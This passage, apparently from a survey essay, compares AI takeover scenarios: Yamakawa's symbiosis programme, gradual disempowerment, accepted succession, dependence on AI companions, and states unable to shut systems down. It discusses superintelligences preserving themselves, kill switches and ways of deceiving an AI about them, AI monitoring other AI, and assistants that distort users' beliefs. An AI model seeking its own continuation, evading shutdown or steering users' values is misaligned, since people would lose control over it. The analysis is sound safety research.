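2. Does AI oppose people, serve them or ignore them?
3. Did people consent, and could they have changed their minds later?
4. Does AI act as one agent or as many?

The standard scenario is a sudden takeover, which *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) summarises as AI systems rapidly seizing control. The AI, whether one system or several acting together, opposes or ignores people and ends up in power without anyone's consent.

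### Yamakawa's plan for life after control

Most safety researchers try to keep AI under human control. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asks what people should do if that fails. Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, named the new field Post-Singularity Symbiosis and gave it three premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will very probably arrive, and stopping its development will be difficult.
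2. A superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and the hardware that supports it. Yamakawa takes this from Bostrom and Omohundro, so the Japanese programme starts from instrumental convergence.
3. People should accept these conditions and look for ways to survive while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

Yamakawa admits that superintelligence might take more than a century, that people might decide to stop, and that someone might find a way to control it. Nobody would need the research in any of those cases, so it is a kind of insurance.

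The research has three parts. The first is about what a superintelligence would want, including at what stage it would no longer need people. The second covers ways to influence it, some of them less friendly than the word "symbiosis" suggests. They include switches that would attack it with electromagnetic pulses, and tricking it into believing that people have other kill switches. Yamakawa warns that such measures could destroy trust. The third is about how people should adapt, and includes ten draft principles for survival, several of which begin "Even under the control of AI".

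In June 2025 Yamakawa turned the programme into a public appeal. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) asks people to sign one sentence, which says humanity's most promising route is to let humans, AIs and other intelligences flourish together, "protecting each other's well-being and averting catastrophic risks". The accompanying text contrasts this with a Western emphasis on guardrails and credits Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions. Yamakawa had conceded in 2024 that a Japanese author's view of the subject could be biased.

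Yamakawa set out four measures at a meeting in Tokyo that July, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025):

- **Emergent machine ethics.** AI systems would develop their own ethics, and researchers would try to steer the process in humanity's favour. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa and three co-authors propose using game theory and simulations of many learning systems to find out when cooperative norms are stable, so that a few rule-breakers can't spread. People would start by teaching AI human values. The co-authors say that a good result is "not inevitable; it is a hope".
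- **An AI immune system.** Other AI systems would detect a system that misbehaves, isolate it and shut it down. The main worry is an "agent chain reaction", in which one system's error spreads among the others faster than people can follow.
- **A treaty of mutual benefit.** People and AI systems would defend each other under an international framework, which would also run the first two measures worldwide.
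- **Resilient human organisations.** Decentralised groups that AI systems trust would help to lead a transition in three stages, from human-led to shared to AI-led governance.

The last stage is an AI takeover, but unlike in the standard scenario, people consent in advance and many AI systems serve them. Yamakawa thinks people may not survive if they manage technologies as dangerous as nuclear weapons on their own, so friendly AI might take charge of them.

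The plan depends on AI systems having a reason to keep their side of the bargain. When someone asked what people could offer them, Yamakawa suggested the robustness that living societies have built up over a very long time. This is a weak bargaining position, since a superintelligence could learn how to be robust in the same way and then no longer need people.

Someone also has to define misbehaviour for the immune system. At the next meeting, described in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa said that evidence should settle disputes about facts, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. Some defences would be simpler, such as cutting off a system within ten seconds if it suddenly used an abnormal amount of computing resources.

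Satoshi Hase, who wrote *BEATLESS*, was one of nine early signatories of the manifesto. As far as the sources show, he supported the programme but did not help design it. His signature is a little surprising, since Lacia's charm is what makes her dangerous in the novel. Another signatory, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, said he agreed almost by reflex and traced this to watching Astro Boy as a child. Lepore's complaint that technology leaders all read the same novels therefore applies to hopeful researchers too.

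Support grew slowly. NDTV reported dozens of signatories in 2025 and called equality with machines the sensitive part of the proposal. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), chaired by Yamakawa, has been part of Japan's AI Alignment Network since January.

### Whether symbiosis still needs alignment

One of the manifesto's first online readers objected that people could coexist as equals with a superintelligence only if they solved the alignment or control problem, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought with a stronger version of this objection. It holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, so people would get no second chance to negotiate.

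Another reader replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and is meant for cases where a superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

The objection is right about the full plan. An immune system protects people only if most of the AI systems in it are on their side. Emergent ethics protects them only if the norms that AI systems develop among themselves extend to much weaker beings, and they may not, just as merchants can be honest with one another and still cheat everyone else. Inoue is more optimistic about what Japanese researchers call the ecosystem scenario, in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on one another. Inoue argues that any system pursuing goals has a strong reason to keep such a network stable. That gives it a reason to protect the parts of the network it needs, which may not include people.

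The reply is right about the cases in between. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also signed early, wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that losing control to AI isn't necessarily an existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. If that happened, a government that had thought about treaties with AI would be better off than one that hadn't. The research therefore makes sense as a supplement to alignment, though the manifesto's warning against relying on "unilateral control" could lead some readers to treat the research as a substitute.

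Zeng Yi's group in Beijing has a more cautious version. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes the joint alignment of human and AI values that Zeng also proposed at Tsinghua, but leaves the final decision with people. This future is not a takeover, but it brings back the control problem, because people would have to enforce their decisions on an AI that can outthink them. The researchers want AI to understand what other minds believe and feel so that it can empathise, and they acknowledge that this ability would also help it deceive.

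### Losing influence without a coup

Before calling any scenario new, one has to compare it with the best English-language account of a slow takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which no AI system seizes anything. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
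2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. AI replaces people in these roles because it is cheaper or better, and this weakens both kinds of influence. Companies and governments that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
4. Where economies, states and cultures already reward things that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more efficiently.
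5. Problems in one area spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may even struggle to feed themselves.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses mostly make what people want because people earn the money that buys it. Without wages, people would have less influence over what businesses make. Every AI system in this future could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

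*Why do we need social singularity* points out that gradual accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism is fair, because a process that takes decades gives people time to strike, vote or ban things. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same pressures would weaken unions, elections and public debate before people could use them. The extent of this probably depends on the country.

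The five types below draw on stories and arguments from earlier sections. A single future can belong to more than one of them.

| Type | Who holds power at the end | What AI does | Consent | One agent or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI | opposes or ignores people | none | one, or several acting together |
| Accepted succession | AI | serves people, at least at first | yes, from the generation that hands over | either |
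| Dependence on loved companions | AI, or the companies behind it | serves its users | person by person, never to the overall result | many |
| A state that can't shut down its own system | officials in name, the system in practice | serves the state | officials agree to each step, citizens rarely | one or a few |
| Domination by foreign owners | people in other countries | serves its owners | little real choice | many |
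| Broken duties | AI or people | serves people, then stops cooperating | people accept a relationship and break its terms | many |

The table includes domination by foreign owners because, for those without power, the result could be much the same as an AI takeover, even though humans would hold the power.

### Accepted succession

In this type of scenario, people decide that AI should replace them as the leading form of intelligence. Each step looks sensible because the machines are better at governing or doing science. This harms later generations, who can't reverse the decision, and it harms everyone if the machines don't care about what people hoped they would continue.

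English-language writers have had this idea for decades. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to reason like people by the 2030s and thought that humanity might then see them as "a worthy successor". Taxes on robot companies would pay for pensions, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". "Police" clauses in the robot companies' basic rules would make law-abiding companies join forces against any that went rogue. Yamakawa proposed much the same thing thirty years later.

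Moravec expected human voters to keep the robot companies in line. Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this: a government funded by taxes on AI has little need to please the people living on its pensions.

Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis* and Liu Cixin's remarks on a future that doesn't belong to humans are both close to Moravec's vision. Yamakawa's attempt to set terms for a succession, with stages and a treaty, is newer. Negotiating would at least let people notice that they are agreeing to a succession, and they might refuse.

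### Dependence on loved companions

AI can gain influence because people love it. Kulveit and colleagues note that a machine can readily offer limitless patience and affection, which most people can't get from other people. Someone who relies on an AI companion for comfort may come to rely on it for news, advice and opinions. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If enough people let their companions form those values, whoever shapes the companions also influences how the country is governed.

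There is some evidence for the first steps. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were much higher when people talked about relationships or health. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

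Users also gave above-average ratings to the conversations in which the researchers saw a moderate or severe risk. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The study measured risks to individuals in single conversations, so it can't show that a society would lose control of anything. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, as when a child defers to a parent.

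*Gradual Disempowerment* already includes AI companions as one of many pressures. Hase's *Beatless* adds that an AI's honesty doesn't protect people, since Lacia wins Arato's trust without hiding what she is. Much English-language work on misaligned AI focuses on detecting systems that deceive people, and a test for deception would find nothing wrong with Lacia.

### A state that can't shut down its own system

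A government may adopt an AI system because it is cheaper and more consistent than officials. The system also has no ambitions of its own, as long as someone controls it. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes AI especially attractive to states that value control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might look around 2049. Elections still happen, but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend, so the real decisions are made in the systems that produce the recommendations.

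Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that citizens will lose influence over the state. They compare an AI-run government to states funded by oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and so tend to listen to them less. Chinese debates also raise the possibility that the rulers themselves will lose power. If officials have dismissed everyone able to do the system's work, they can't use the "one-click control" in China's safety framework without stopping hospitals or food deliveries. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) similarly argues that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience, so a kill switch is "a comfort only while machines remain fallible".

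Lem had already described this mechanism, which he called "electrocracy", in Poland in 1964. The Chinese case adds the possibility that a strong state is more exposed than a weak one, because it can put a single system everywhere and silence the people who complain about it. A system with a mistaken goal would keep making the same mistake, and nobody could risk correcting it.

### Domination by foreign owners

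Birhane's argument about technology companies in Africa would also apply to a future in which AI does most of the world's work. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the money that once paid workers goes elsewhere. In a country that owns no AI, it would go abroad, and the government would have little tax revenue to replace the lost wages.

English-language researchers often discuss the danger that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, but they less often ask where those people live. A country can lose control of an AI system that its owner in another country still controls, and a test for loss of control at the owner's headquarters would not detect this.

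This fear isn't confined to poor countries. Panellists at Yamakawa's second meeting asked how Japan could monitor opaque AI systems developed overseas, and they wanted domestic data centres. At a Tokyo symposium in October 2026, the laboratory Sakana AI (2026) announced that it would build its own language models from scratch. Its chief executive, David Ha, spoke about Japan's AI sovereignty. The same month, Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026).

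### Broken duties

The last type of scenario comes from Lewis and colleagues' idea of AI as kin. People bring AI systems into their families and workplaces as something like relatives, then treat them as disposable. This may accustom people to cruelty, so that they treat one another worse. AI systems may also learn from the record of how people treated them, and *Emergent Machine Ethics* suggests that present conduct could shape how a superintelligence sees humanity. AI relatives would also have duties to people, and could abandon those who relied on them.

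The view of Lewis and colleagues is far from some English-language thinking. Moravec, for example, saw "few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because an engineer could build a robot to enjoy it. Lewis and colleagues would answer that keeping a willing slave still corrupts the owner. If they are right, owning such machines could harm people even if the machines feel nothing and never rebel, and no takeover scenario covers that harm.

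The idea that AI would remember how it was treated is much more speculative. Tice and colleagues found that text about AI affects how models act, so records of cruelty toward AI might too, but nobody has shown this for a superintelligence.

### A care assistant that outgrows its supervisors

In this scenario, an ageing country gives an AI assistant to every old person who lives alone. The assistant talks with them, reminds them to take their medicine and books nurses' visits. It also advises the health ministry on where to send staff. Nurses check its decisions at first. After five years, patients do worse on average when nurses overrule it, so the ministry tells nurses to stop overruling it. The assistant never lies or disobeys. The table shows this scenario under three of the types.

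| | Loved companion | State that can't shut it down | Foreign owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | People prefer it to nurses in a hurry | It plans staffing and saves money | A foreign company supplies it cheaply, and local rivals close |
| After it outgrows its supervisors | People ask it how to vote and whether to forgive their children | The ministry dismisses the planners who could work without it | The company raises the price and decides which treatments it recommends |
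| When someone tries to change course | Users and their families campaign to keep it | The only estimate of how many people a shutdown would kill comes from the assistant | The company threatens to leave and take the records with it |
| What would have helped | More human company, and limits on the advice it gives | Staff who keep their skills, and regular trials without it | Public ownership of the records, and a copy the country can run itself |

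Patients would rate the assistant highly in the first column, just as Claude's users approved of the riskier conversations. Turning the assistant off in one region for a week each year would be a good test in the second column, because it would show whether nurses could still cope without it. It would show little in the first, where people would probably want their companion back more than ever. Testing whether the assistant resists shutdown would find no resistance in any column.

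*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that dependence alone isn't disempowerment. The existential danger begins when people permanently lose any realistic way to challenge decisions and change the arrangements. In this story, old people could love the assistant and nurses could forget how to draw up a rota without much harm, as long as parliament could still replace the assistant.

The remedies can also conflict. If the government takes over the assistant to solve its problem with the foreign company, it may later be unable to shut the system down. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Their example is a state that pays people an income when AI takes their jobs. The payments replace lost wages, but people then rely on a government that no longer needs them.
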